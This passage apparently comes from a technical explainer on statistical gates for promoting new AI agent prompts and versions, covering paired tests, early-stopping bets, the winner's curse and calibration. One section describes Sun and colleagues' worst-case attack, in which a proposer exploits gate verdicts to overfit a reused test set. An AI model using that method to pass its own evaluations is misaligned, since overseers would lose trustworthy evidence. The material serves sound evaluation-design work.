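Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Berger (1980) proposed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for buyers who must decide whether a product meets several standards at once. For example, an industry specification for upholstery fabric set nine standards covering strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Some measurements are continuous, others are counts, and many are probably correlated. A realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to build, but testing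 each standard separately is easy. The evidence in an acceptance gate is similarly mixed, so the same approach is useful there.

Berger also shows that, under mild conditions, the 5% limit is exact. A candidate's chance of wrongly passing is closest to 5% when it only just fails one requirement and is excellent on all others. A candidate that fails two requirements is less likely to pass, and if the errors are independent, its chance is at most 0.25%.

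Loosening the thresholds because of that smaller figure is risky, since the figure applies only to candidates that fail both requirements. If each of two checks wrongly passes a failing candidate 22% of the time, a candidate that fails both requirements gets through about 5% of the time, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. But one that fails a single requirement could get through 22% of the time, and a search that optimises one score can easily produce candidates with a single serious weakness.

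The thresholds also affect how many good products the buyer rejects. Using a theorem by Erich Lehmann, Berger shows that, under stricter conditions, no other test in a broad class has a lower risk of rejecting an acceptable product for the same limit on accepting a bad one. Extra checks can still cause many false rejections, because an acceptable candidate has to pass all of them.

A gate that promotes a candidate for improving on at least one of several objectives needs a correction for the number of tests. If a candidate improves on none of five objectives, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each objective would have to pass at the 1% level.

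*Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, contrasts the two methods. In its fabric example, a batch is acceptable only if its mean breaking strength is above 50 pounds and its probability of passing a flammability test is above 0.95. The buyer starts by assuming that the batch misses at least one of these requirements, and rejects that assumption only if both tests pass. When any one test is enough to reject the starting assumption, the notes use a *union-intersection test*, in which the error rates of the separate tests must add up to the overall limit.

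The same issue arises in clinical trials that measure several outcomes, known as endpoints. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance on multiple endpoints that false conclusions become more likely as a trial analyses more endpoints without statistical adjustment. In an earlier draft, the FDA lists trials that require a benefit on every primary endpoint among the cases where the error rate does not rise or needs no adjustment.

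The 5% guarantee for a conjunction holds only if each check's actual error rate is 5% or less. If a check relies on a judge that overrates the candidate, its error rate may be much higher, no matter how many cases the company tests. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time, so a company that tests hundreds of unfit candidates in a loop should expect to promote some of them.

### An acceptance rule with objectives, protections and mandatory checks

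*Evidence-Governed Evolution*, the framework that Lonkar proposes, combines "at least one" and "every" in a single rule. The team first chooses one or more *primary objectives*, which it wants to improve, and *protected capabilities*, which it wants to keep. For each measure r, Δ<sub>r</sub> is the candidate's true score minus the score of the version it is compared with. A candidate qualifies if it meets three conditions:

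- For at least one primary objective, Δ<sub>r</sub> ≥ δ<sub>r</sub>, where δ<sub>r</sub> is the smallest improvement worth having.
- For every protected capability, Δ<sub>r</sub> ≥ −ε<sub>r</sub>, where ε<sub>r</sub> is the tolerance, the largest loss that the team will accept.
- Every mandatory check returns "true".

The mandatory checks cover conditions such as tool permissions, data access limits, spending limits and human approval. A program can verify many of these exactly. Lonkar allows a trained classifier to help sort cases, but not to be the only safeguard where a violation would be unacceptable.

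No test measures Δ<sub>r</sub> exactly, so the gate uses a cautious estimate called a lower confidence bound. If a candidate solves 3 percentage points more tasks than the incumbent and the test's uncertainty is 2 points, the lower bound is 1 point. If the team wants an improvement of at least 2 points, the candidate does not yet qualify, even though its measured gain is above 2. For a measure scored by a judge, the gate also subtracts an allowance for how much the judge may overrate the candidate.

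The team has to choose the objectives, protected capabilities, margins and checks before it sees the results. Adding a protected capability or a mandatory check can only make promotion harder. But adding a primary objective gives the candidate another way to qualify, so a team that tested 20 measures and then named the one with the largest gain as its objective would be exploiting chance. A measure can change roles between projects. For example, cost might be the primary objective in one and a protected measure in the next.

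In the invented example of the support agent with a new prompt, the company could make the number of held-out tasks solved its primary objective. It could treat the match between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate as a protected capability, and require that the agent take no forbidden actions. The judge's score of 8.4 would then not affect the decision unless the company had named open-ended quality as an objective or a protected capability before the test.

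Lonkar also limits false promotions over a series of candidates. If α is the total permitted error and R is the number of objectives and protected capabilities, each test of candidate number j gets an error allowance of 3α/(π²j²R). The deduction for an overrating judge gets a second allowance of the same size. These allowances add up to α even if the series never ends, because the sum of 1/j² is π²/6. Later candidates need stronger evidence because their allowances are smaller; the tenth candidate's is a hundredth of the first's.

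Dividing by R is stricter than necessary if the only aim is to limit false promotions. By Berger's argument, only the primary objectives need this correction. The protected capabilities do not have to share an allowance, because a candidate must pass all of them. For the first candidate in a gate with three tests, removing the division would reduce the sample a protected test needs by about a fifth. Keeping it gives Lonkar a stronger guarantee, that all the lower bounds are correct at the same time, including those for rejected candidates. The guarantees are proved, but Lonkar has tested the gate only on simulated data, not on a working agent.

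### Why protected capabilities need a fixed reference

Lonkar's rule requires candidates to beat the current incumbent on a primary objective, but it compares their protected capabilities with those of a *fixed reference*, an approved version that stays the same across promotions. Without a fixed reference, small permitted losses could add up. Suppose an agent answers 90% of delivery questions correctly, and the gate allows a loss of one percentage point. If the gate compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, ten promotions can lose a point each and lower the figure to 80% without failing a check. If it compares every candidate with the original agent, no promoted version may fall below 89%.

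Medical researchers call this kind of decline *biocreep*. It can occur when a trial only has to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* models four successive treatments, each compared only with the one before. They are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves when trials compare each generation only with the previous one. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the older drug's original trials against a placebo, which is similar to keeping a fixed reference.

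A fixed reference does not protect later improvements. If the incumbent now answers 95% of delivery questions correctly, a candidate that answers only 89% correctly still passes, even though accuracy would drop by six percentage points. The team could prevent this by also requiring candidates to pass a comparison with the incumbent. Adding a required check cannot raise the false-promotion rate. The team could also make the incumbent the new reference.

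Lonkar lets a team replace the reference only after a *bridge test*, which compares the proposed reference with the old one on every protected capability. The test uses new data and its own share of the error budget. The lower bound on the difference must be at least −ρ, where ρ is the tolerance for that replacement.

Suppose the team has replaced the reference K times, with tolerances ρ<sub>1</sub> to ρ<sub>K</sub>. If Q(A) is the current version's true score on a protected capability and Q(A<sub>0</sub>) is the original reference's, then

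Q(A) − Q(A<sub>0</sub>) ≥ −(ε + ρ<sub>1</sub> + … + ρ<sub>K</sub>).

The current version is at most ε below the current reference, which is at most ρ<sub>K</sub> below the previous one, and so on back to the original. The total loss from the original is therefore at most the sum of these tolerances. For example, with a tolerance of 1 point for candidates and 0.5 points for each of three reference replacements, the total loss is at most 2.5 points. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − α over the whole series.

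How well this works depends on how often the team replaces the reference. If every promoted version becomes the new reference and each replacement allows a 1-point loss, the bound on the tenth version's total loss is 1 + 9 × 1 = 10 points, which is too loose to offer protection. Setting ρ to zero would keep that bound at ε, but a new reference would then have to be measurably better than the old one, so a version that was only equal would usually fail the bridge test.

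The steps can be added together only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same mix of tasks. If the company starts selling a new product and rewrites its delivery tests, a 1-point loss on the old tests and a 1-point loss on the new ones can't be added to get a 2-point loss. The team would have to run the old reference on the new tests and start a new series from there.

### Outcomes other than pass and fail

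A conjunctive rule must also specify what happens when a check returns no result. The AGO gate of Zeloni and colleagues assigns one of four states to each test case, then one to the whole run. The team sets each check to observe, review or block. If a check set to observe fails, the failure appears in the report but does not affect the decision.

| State | When a test case gets it | When the whole run gets it |
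|---|---|---|
| Block | It fails a check set to block, or one on a fixed list of critical checks | At least one case has the state "block" |
| Not evaluable | No check returned a result | Every case has the state "not evaluable" |
| Manual review | It fails a check set to review | At least one case has the state "manual review" or "not evaluable", and none has "block" |
| Promote | It has results, and no failed check calls for review or a block | Every case has the state "promote" |

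The critical checks detect problems such as exposed personal data, leaked passwords, forbidden phrases and answers based on the wrong version of a document. Failing any one of them blocks the candidate, no matter how many good answers it gives. This applies even if someone has set that check to "observe" by mistake.

Missing evidence never counts as a pass, so a case with no results can lead to "not evaluable" or "manual review" but never to promotion. Suppose a judge returns usable scores for only 80 of 100 cases, and 76 of those pass. The pass rate among the scored cases is 95%, but the rate across all 100 could be from 76% to 96%. The missing cases may also be unusually difficult, since a very long conversation, for instance, might confuse both the agent and the judge.

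The rule for individual cases does not guarantee this by itself. If one check passes and six others leave no record, the case has a result and no failures, so its state would be "promote". The AGO software reduces this risk by recording malformed judge scores as errors and showing timeouts in the results. It would be safer to list in advance which results each case must have and treat any missing result as a failure.

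A check can also run normally without examining anything. For example, a search for forbidden phrases will pass an empty answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *vacuity* and found 47 such checks in their own software, all of which had passed review and shipped. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known citations, so the check skipped any invented case that cited an unfamiliar series of law reports. A gate can guard against vacuity by requiring each check to report how many items it examined.

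In the invented support-agent example, the company ran the trap conversations only on the candidate. It therefore cannot yet check a requirement that the candidate take no more forbidden actions than the incumbent. It could check a fixed limit, such as no forbidden actions in 300 trap runs, without testing the incumbent.

A complete test can also be inconclusive. In Lonkar's framework, this happens when the candidate's lower bound misses a threshold but the data do not show that it has failed the requirement. The incumbent then stays in use, and Lonkar permits further testing only if the team planned it in advance or uses a method designed for repeated looks at the data. Otherwise, a team could keep testing until the candidate passed by chance.

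The middle states work only if people have time to review the cases sent to them. Under the AGO rule, one case marked for review sends the whole run to a person. If each faultless case has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 87% of runs with 200 faultless cases will need review.

The gate's safety also depends on the reviewers. Zeloni and colleagues simulated the statistical part of their gate, which compares the pass rates of the candidate and the incumbent. With 200 cases per version and the stricter of two settings, it promoted 22.2% of candidates whose pass rate was 5 percentage points worse, blocked 36.2% and sent 41.6% to manual review. A simple rule that tolerated a measured loss of 3 points promoted 29.3%. The simulation did not include the reviewers' decisions. If they approved half of the candidates sent to them, the gate and reviewers together would promote 43% of the worse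 candidates, more than the simple rule.

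## Task tests: is the candidate better than the incumbent?

In the invented support example, the candidate solved 806 of the 1,000 held-out tasks and the incumbent solved 780. A program checked every outcome, so a judge's bias cannot explain the lead, but chance still might, because a different 1,000 tasks would have given different totals. The candidate also failed 70 tasks that the incumbent solved. The task test in an acceptance gate should guard against promoting a candidate that leads only by chance or has lost abilities the incumbent has. It does not guard against a candidate that solves more tasks because it dropped a safeguard.

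### Greedy acceptance

Greedy acceptance promotes a candidate that beats the incumbent by any margin. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two differ on 166 of 1,000 tasks, as in the example. Each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either version, so the candidate comes out ahead about 47% of the time. A candidate that is really one percentage point worse still comes out ahead about 20% of the time. A loop that tests dozens of such candidates will almost certainly promote several.

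GEPA, a tool that evolves prompts, uses greedy acceptance by default, according to the *Acceptance Criterion* page of its manual. It runs a new prompt and its parent on a small batch of examples and accepts the new prompt if its total score is higher. The manual warns that a total can hide changes on individual examples. When Hu and Tang ran the tool, each batch held three examples, so one lucky answer could decide whether a prompt was accepted. Wrongly accepting a prompt does less harm here than in a deployed system, because the prompt only joins a pool. But GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest score on a validation set, so its final choice is also greedy.

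### Comparing both versions on the same tasks

If the company had tested the two versions on different sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been about 1.8 percentage points, which is large compared with a lead of 2.6 points. A *paired comparison*, which runs both versions on the same tasks, reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points in this example. Without pairing, the company would need roughly twice as many tasks per version to get the same precision.

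*McNemar's test*, published in 1947, uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ, because the others don't show which version is better. Here, both versions solved 710 tasks and both failed 124. On the other 166, the candidate won 96 and lost 70. If the versions were equally good, each of these 166 tasks would be like a fair coin toss. The one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 96 heads in 166 tosses, which is about 0.026, so the candidate passes at the usual 5% level.

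A 95% confidence interval for the true gain, which the p-value does not measure, runs from about 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points, so the new prompt may be much better or hardly better at all. The calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If 40 of them are rewordings of one complaint about a late parcel, the set provides less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would.

The result is even weaker if the company wrote several prompts and tested only the best one for significance. Suppose it wrote five, none of them better than the incumbent. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do as well as this candidate is about 12%, and with ten prompts it is about 23%. The true figures are probably lower, because the prompts resemble one another and are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are usually correlated. The Bonferroni correction is valid whether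 or not the errors are correlated. For five prompts it sets a p-value limit of 1%, which the candidate fails to meet.

### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several candidates also exaggerates how good the winner is. Every measured gain is a true gain plus an error, and a candidate with a lucky error is more likely to win. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the *winner's curse*.

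Hu and Tang derive its size for a single round on fresh test items. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and e that of each candidate's own measurement error, and assume that both follow normal distributions. The best of K candidates then overstates its gain on average by

(1 − s²/(s² + e²)) × √(s² + e²) × κ,

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.03 for four candidates. If s and e are both 5 percentage points, the winner looks about 3.6 points better than it is. With 16 times as many items, e falls to 1.25 points and the exaggeration to about 0.3.

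The winner's curse applies even to a single candidate if the gate acts only on positive results. Suppose a candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent and the test's standard error is also 2 points. A gate that promotes any candidate with a positive measured gain will pass this one about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages about 1 point, so a 2-point loss is recorded as an improvement.

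In their main experiments, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: classifying questions, classifying messages from bank customers and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 items, which it reused in every round. Hu and Tang measured the true gains on 600 held-out items.

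Rewrites after the first lost 0.2 to 13.5 points on average, depending on the setting, and using a larger model as the proposer made little difference. With 16 selection items, the best rewrite in a round kept only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage over the round's average when tested on other items.

The overestimates grew over whole runs. In the two researchers' preregistered study, with eight runs per setting, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on a 16-item selection set than on the held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. For loops with 16 items on the bank messages, the reported gain averaged 12.5 points, but performance ended 0.6 points below where it started.

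Reported gains still exceeded true gains when the loops started from a good instruction. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. With 16 selection items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank messages, but the true changes were a loss of 2.2 points and no change. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the true gains were 4.3 and 1.8. Each setting had four runs.

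GEPA's validation scores were just as misleading with 16 validation items. They showed a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, where the true gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on bank messages, where it was 1.2. With 256 items, the reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points, but the larger set did not produce better prompts, even with a larger budget. Scoring a prompt on fewer items takes less compute, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts with the small set, which seems to have made up for the poorer selection.

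Stricter acceptance rules did not help these loops. With 16 items, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. On question classification, McNemar's test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

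The size of the selection set explains much of this. With 16 items, a candidate needs at least five wins, even with no losses, to pass McNemar's test at 5%, because four wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.0625. An instruction that raises accuracy by 10 points gains fewer than two items on average, so most real improvements fail the test. A larger selection set helped more than a stricter rule. On question classification, going from 16 to 256 items raised the true gain of greedy loops from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model, and from 14.0 to 20.4 with the larger one. The larger set made no clear difference on the mathematics problems, where there was little to gain.

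These experiments cover short instructions and automatically scored answers. The largest proposer had 27 billion parameters, so a frontier model might produce a better mix of candidates. A bad promotion also does more harm at a company that promotes one prompt a month than in a loop that can correct it in the next round.

### PACE, a test that can stop early

McNemar's test requires the company to fix the number of tasks in advance, since checking the p-value after every task would give a candidate many chances to pass by luck. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that stays valid however often one looks. It treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate:

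1. Start with a wealth of 1, and choose α, the largest acceptable chance of a false promotion. The usual choice is 5%.
2. Run both versions on the next task. If both succeed or both fail, the wealth stays the same.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Promote the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

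Each bet stakes half of the current wealth. If the versions are equally good, a gain and a loss are equally likely, so the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most one in 20. The test can therefore stop as soon as wealth reaches that level without raising the chance of wrongly favoring the candidate above one in 20. Eight wins in a row multiply the starting wealth by 25.6 and end the test, so detecting a large improvement takes few tasks.

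The test is poor at detecting small improvements. In the invented example, 96 wins and 70 losses leave a final wealth below 0.0001, so the candidate could have passed only if enough of its wins had come early. Staking half the wealth each time is too aggressive for a slight advantage, because the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. This candidate won 58%. Even the best fixed stake for this record, about 16% of the wealth, would have ended at 7.7, well below the 20 needed to pass. Allowing the test to stop at any time makes it harder to pass, so a record that passes McNemar's test can fail this one.

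The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so a long loop can still make false promotions. It also applies only if the candidate was chosen without using the test tasks. As Hu and Tang point out, the guarantee no longer holds if the loop picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the tasks across rounds. ZayxShawn accepts that the theorem does not cover reuse over a whole run, and relies on experiments for that case.

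Those experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The loop reused the same 40 test questions for every decision, and another 120 questions were used to audit the results. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so every run offered one large, real improvement. Greedy acceptance made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run on average, of which 30% to 42% were false according to the audit. PACE made one change per run, the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules reached the same final accuracy. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the average difference may be chance.

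In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit labelled 72% to 100% of them false. PACE made fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so the results support testing for significance in general more than betting in particular. The advantage of betting was that PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance in the first experiment.

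The evidence that the false promotions did any damage is weaker. The audit counts a promotion as false if accuracy stays the same or falls, so even a harmless rewording can count as one. With the 3-billion-parameter model, every greedy change in the second experiment was false by this definition, yet accuracy ended where it began. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 4.9 points, though that figure comes from three runs.

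Hu and Tang found a similar decline on the bank messages in their early runs, also three per setting. The decline did not recur in their registered study, where four of eight loops lost accuracy and the average loss of 0.6 points was smaller than its standard error. The registered study was not an exact replication, because it did not use a 0.5-billion-parameter model, its models' answers did not vary at random, and PACE was not among the rules it tested. The evidence that greedy loops promote many useless changes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those changes make a system worse.

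### Reusing the same test tasks

A held-out set is no longer held out once a loop has used it to choose a candidate. Sun and colleagues distinguish three ways in which repeated use can produce false promotions. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by chance, and testing over many rounds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. A correction for the number of tests covers both. The third is that each verdict gives the proposer information about the test tasks, so later candidates can come to fit those particular tasks. An ordinary correction does not account for this.

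The proof shows how little information a proposer needs. An agent can have a quirk that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others, so that it makes no difference on average across all possible tasks. On any one test set, though, the quirk will help or hurt a little by luck. The proposer attaches each new quirk to a tiny real improvement, sized so that the gate promotes the candidate only if the quirk helps on the test set. Every promotion is then correct, but it also shows the proposer a quirk that raises the score on that test set.

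After P promotions, the proposer submits a last candidate that strengthens all P lucky quirks and contains no real improvement. The lucky gains add up in proportion to P, whereas random noise grows only with √P. The candidate's standardised gain (its measured gain divided by its standard error) therefore grows with √P and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Sun and colleagues prove this for gates that promote when the standardised gain passes a threshold set in advance. With enough promotions and a large enough test set, the attack almost always succeeds unless the square of the threshold grows roughly as fast as P ln(Kt/P), where t is the number of rounds and K the number of candidates per round.

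The attack is a worst case. It needs graded scores, so it does not directly apply to pass/fail tests, and it needs a proposer that tries to exploit the gate. A language model trying to improve a support agent may learn much less from the verdicts. Still, the result shows that a gate cannot use one test set forever at a constant level of strictness.

The gate that Sun and colleagues propose combines *limited feedback*, where the proposer learns only the verdicts, with a *shrinking error budget*. In round t, after p earlier promotions, each comparison gets the error allowance

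δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K<sup>p+1</sup>].

Half of δ goes to a paired test like McNemar's, and the other half to a lower bound on the total improvement since the start. The allowances for all possible promotion histories add up to at most α, so the chance of any false promotion in the whole run is also at most α. This is much stronger than PACE's per-decision guarantee.

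The table applies these rules to the invented example, where the versions differ on 166 tasks. It shows how many of those tasks a candidate must win at α = 5%.

| Rule | Wins needed | Losses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 84 | 82 |
| McNemar's test, one candidate | 95 | 71 |
| McNemar's test, best of five candidates | 99 | 67 |
| Shrinking budget, first test, one candidate | 100 | 66 |
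| PACE, if the wealth has not reached 20 earlier | 108 | 58 |
| Shrinking budget, fourth test after two promotions, one candidate per test | 109 | 57 |
| Shrinking budget, eleventh round after three promotions, eight candidates per round | 126 | 40 |

With 96 wins, the company's candidate passes only greedy acceptance and the uncorrected McNemar's test. The last two rows show why it is better to test rarely. A developer can pick the most promising candidate using separate development data, then submit only that one to the gate. K is then 1, and only the rounds in which the gate runs a test count towards t.

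In the data-classification experiment described earlier, Sun and colleagues combined their gate with this kind of screening, using a development set of 20,000 examples. In further runs with 2,000 evaluation cases, the screened search used the evaluation set only about four times in 200 rounds. A variant that tested one candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but it promoted only one candidate per run on average. Much of the progress therefore came from the screening, while the gate was largely responsible for preventing false promotions.

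Simpler rules did fairly well in the same experiment. McNemar's test at 5%, with no correction, made 4 false promotions over 30 runs, against 75 for greedy acceptance, and ended 6.45 points above the start. Dividing the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons eliminated false promotions but reduced the gain to 2.35 points. Such a severe correction reduces the gain much less when the test set is large. With 10,000 evaluation cases, the same strict rule gained 6.90 points, close to the 7.19 of greedy acceptance.

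Using new tasks in every round would prevent candidates from adapting to old ones, but the company would still have to correct for repeated testing and for picking the best of several candidates. New tasks are also expensive, because 20 rounds of 1,000 tasks require 20,000 tasks with reliable answers. They may not produce a better system either. When Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every round in one setting, with three runs, the final gain did not rise.

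Another use of fresh tasks, which takes fewer evaluations, is to check the loop's reported gain at the end. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and a team needs several hundred items to detect a gain of a few points.

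A gate should also record how much error it has already allowed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that counts changes to an agent against a fixed error budget. In every round, it writes a certificate with the decision and the amount of the budget used, so an auditor can later check whether the system stayed within the budget. But the reported gains on coding tasks are not evidence that the gate on changes to the agent's prompt and tools works, because Sengupta left that gate out of the live runs to save time.

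### Limiting what a candidate may break

McNemar's test asks whether a candidate wins more tasks than it loses, so with enough tasks it will accept a candidate that breaks a great many. The invented candidate breaks 70 of the 780 tasks that the incumbent solved, or 9%. *SAGE* proposes a rule that limits such losses directly. A candidate with w wins and ℓ losses must meet three conditions:

- Its discounted gain, w − λℓ, is positive. The weight λ is at least 1 and says how many repaired tasks make up for one broken task.
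- A one-sided paired test shows that the share of wins among the differing tasks is above λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, this is McNemar's test.
- The share of the incumbent's solved tasks that it breaks is no higher than a fixed cap.

If λ is 1 and the cap is 10%, the company's candidate passes at the 5% level. If λ is 2, so that one broken task counts as much as two repaired ones, its discounted gain is 96 − 140 = −44 and it fails. It also fails for any other λ above 1.37 or any cap below 9%. The company has to choose λ and the cap before the test. A customer who loses an answer they relied on will probably mind more than another customer will appreciate gaining one, which is a reason to set λ above 1.

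*SAGE* compares this rule with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four models. In each setting, the same optimiser edited a document of an agent's working procedures, and both rules had the same budget. Under greedy acceptance, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent had solved before. The new rule reduced this share in 19 of the 20 settings and matched it in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, the share fell from 42.8% to zero.

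A rule that caps regressions should reduce them, so the final scores are more informative than the number of regressions. The scores were higher than under greedy acceptance in all 20 settings, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing the versions task by task, which counts broken tasks, accounted for 6.20 points of the gain. Adding the significance test, which guards against chance results, contributed the other 2.53.

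This is a much better result for strict gates than Hu and Tang found. Their rule differed in that it gave no extra penalty for broken tasks. The systems also differed, since an agent's working procedures can fail in more ways than a short instruction for sorting questions. But *SAGE* does not report how much its scores vary between runs, and its thresholds were tuned. Its guarantee also covers only a single comparison, while the loop reused its validation tasks throughout. Repeated runs are needed to confirm the advantage in final scores.

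Some apparent regressions are noise. An agent whose answers vary may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same prompt. The company can measure this by running the incumbent twice on the same 1,000 tasks. If it fails 60 tasks on the second run that it solved on the first, most of the candidate's 70 losses may be noise. If it fails only five such tasks, the new prompt probably caused most of the 70 losses, and someone should read those cases before the company promotes the candidate.

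## Calibration: does the candidate's confidence match its accuracy?

In the invented support example, the new prompt raised the agent's success rate from 78.0% to 80.6% and its average stated confidence from 80% to 91%. The incumbent's confidence is 2 points above its success rate, and the candidate's is about 10 points above. If an agent is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence.

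The gap between confidence and accuracy matters because people and software use an agent's confidence to decide when to check its work. The table divides the 1,000 held-out tasks by the confidence each version stated.

| Stated confidence | Incumbent: tasks | Incumbent: solved | Candidate: tasks | Candidate: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 470 (94%) | 800 | 672 (84%) |
| 0.75 | 300 | 216 (72%) | 200 | 134 (67%) |
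| 0.50 | 200 | 94 (47%) | 0 | – |

Suppose the company lets the agent close a case alone when its confidence is at least 0.9, and sends the rest to a person. The incumbent would close 500 cases alone and get 30 of them wrong. The candidate would close 800 and get 128 wrong. The candidate fails fewer tasks overall (194 against 220), but more than four times as many failures would reach customers unchecked.

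Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right answer that sounds hesitant. In a chain of agents, an overconfident mistake by one component passes straight into the next step.

### Two measures and what they miss

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

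ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If each row of the table is a bin, the candidate's ECE is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.104. The incumbent's is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.020.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence p<sub>i</sub> and the outcome y<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

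Brier score = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)².

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence scores 0.9025, while a right one scores 0.0025. The candidate's 128 wrong answers at 0.95 therefore account for most of its overall score of 0.163. The incumbent's overall score is 0.139.

If the candidate stated 0.806 for every task, it would have a perfect ECE because its confidence would match its accuracy, but nobody could use that confidence to choose which cases to check. The next table includes this hypothetical agent and adds *AUROC*, which measures discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

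| Measure | Incumbent | Candidate | Candidate stating 0.806 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The candidate's Brier score would improve if it stated a confidence of 0.806 for every task. Its confidence carries a little information (AUROC 0.59), but its overconfidence worsens the score more than that information improves it.

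ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. A candidate might give 100 answers at a confidence of 0.82, of which 92 are right, and another 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are right. In one bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.10.

Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE), because chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated agent whose confidence scores fall evenly into five bins between 0.5 and 1, measured ECE would average about 0.11 on 40 cases, 0.05 on 200 and 0.016 on 2,000. A gate with a limit of 0.10 and only 40 cases would therefore often reject this agent.

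The Brier score has a different weakness because it rewards accuracy as well as calibrated confidence. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6 scores 0.24. A candidate that is right 80% of the time and always states 0.95 scores a better 0.18, even though its confidence is 15 points too high. But the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability for each answer. An agent that always states its base rate therefore scores worse than an equally accurate agent that correctly states lower confidence for its doubtful answers.

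A gate should therefore pair a limit on ECE with a requirement that a candidate cannot meet by stating the same confidence for every answer. This could be a minimum AUROC, or a Brier score below a × (1 − a), where a is the candidate's own accuracy. A candidate that always stated a as its confidence would score exactly a × (1 − a). In the example, the incumbent passes the Brier test with a score of 0.139 against a limit of 0.172, while the candidate fails with a score of 0.163 against a limit of 0.156.

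### What recalibration can repair

A company can correct an agent's confidence without changing its answers. It records how often the agent is right at each level of confidence, then replaces the stated numbers with those frequencies. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), using 23,391 answers to olympiad mathematics problems by copies of gpt-oss-120b. The stated confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of the answers were right. The team used *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never falls as the stated confidence rises, and evaluated it on problems left out of the fitting. ECE had been 0.278 and fell to 0.008, while the Brier score, which had been 0.302, improved to 0.208. AUROC stayed at 0.72 because the correction leaves the order of the confidence numbers almost intact.

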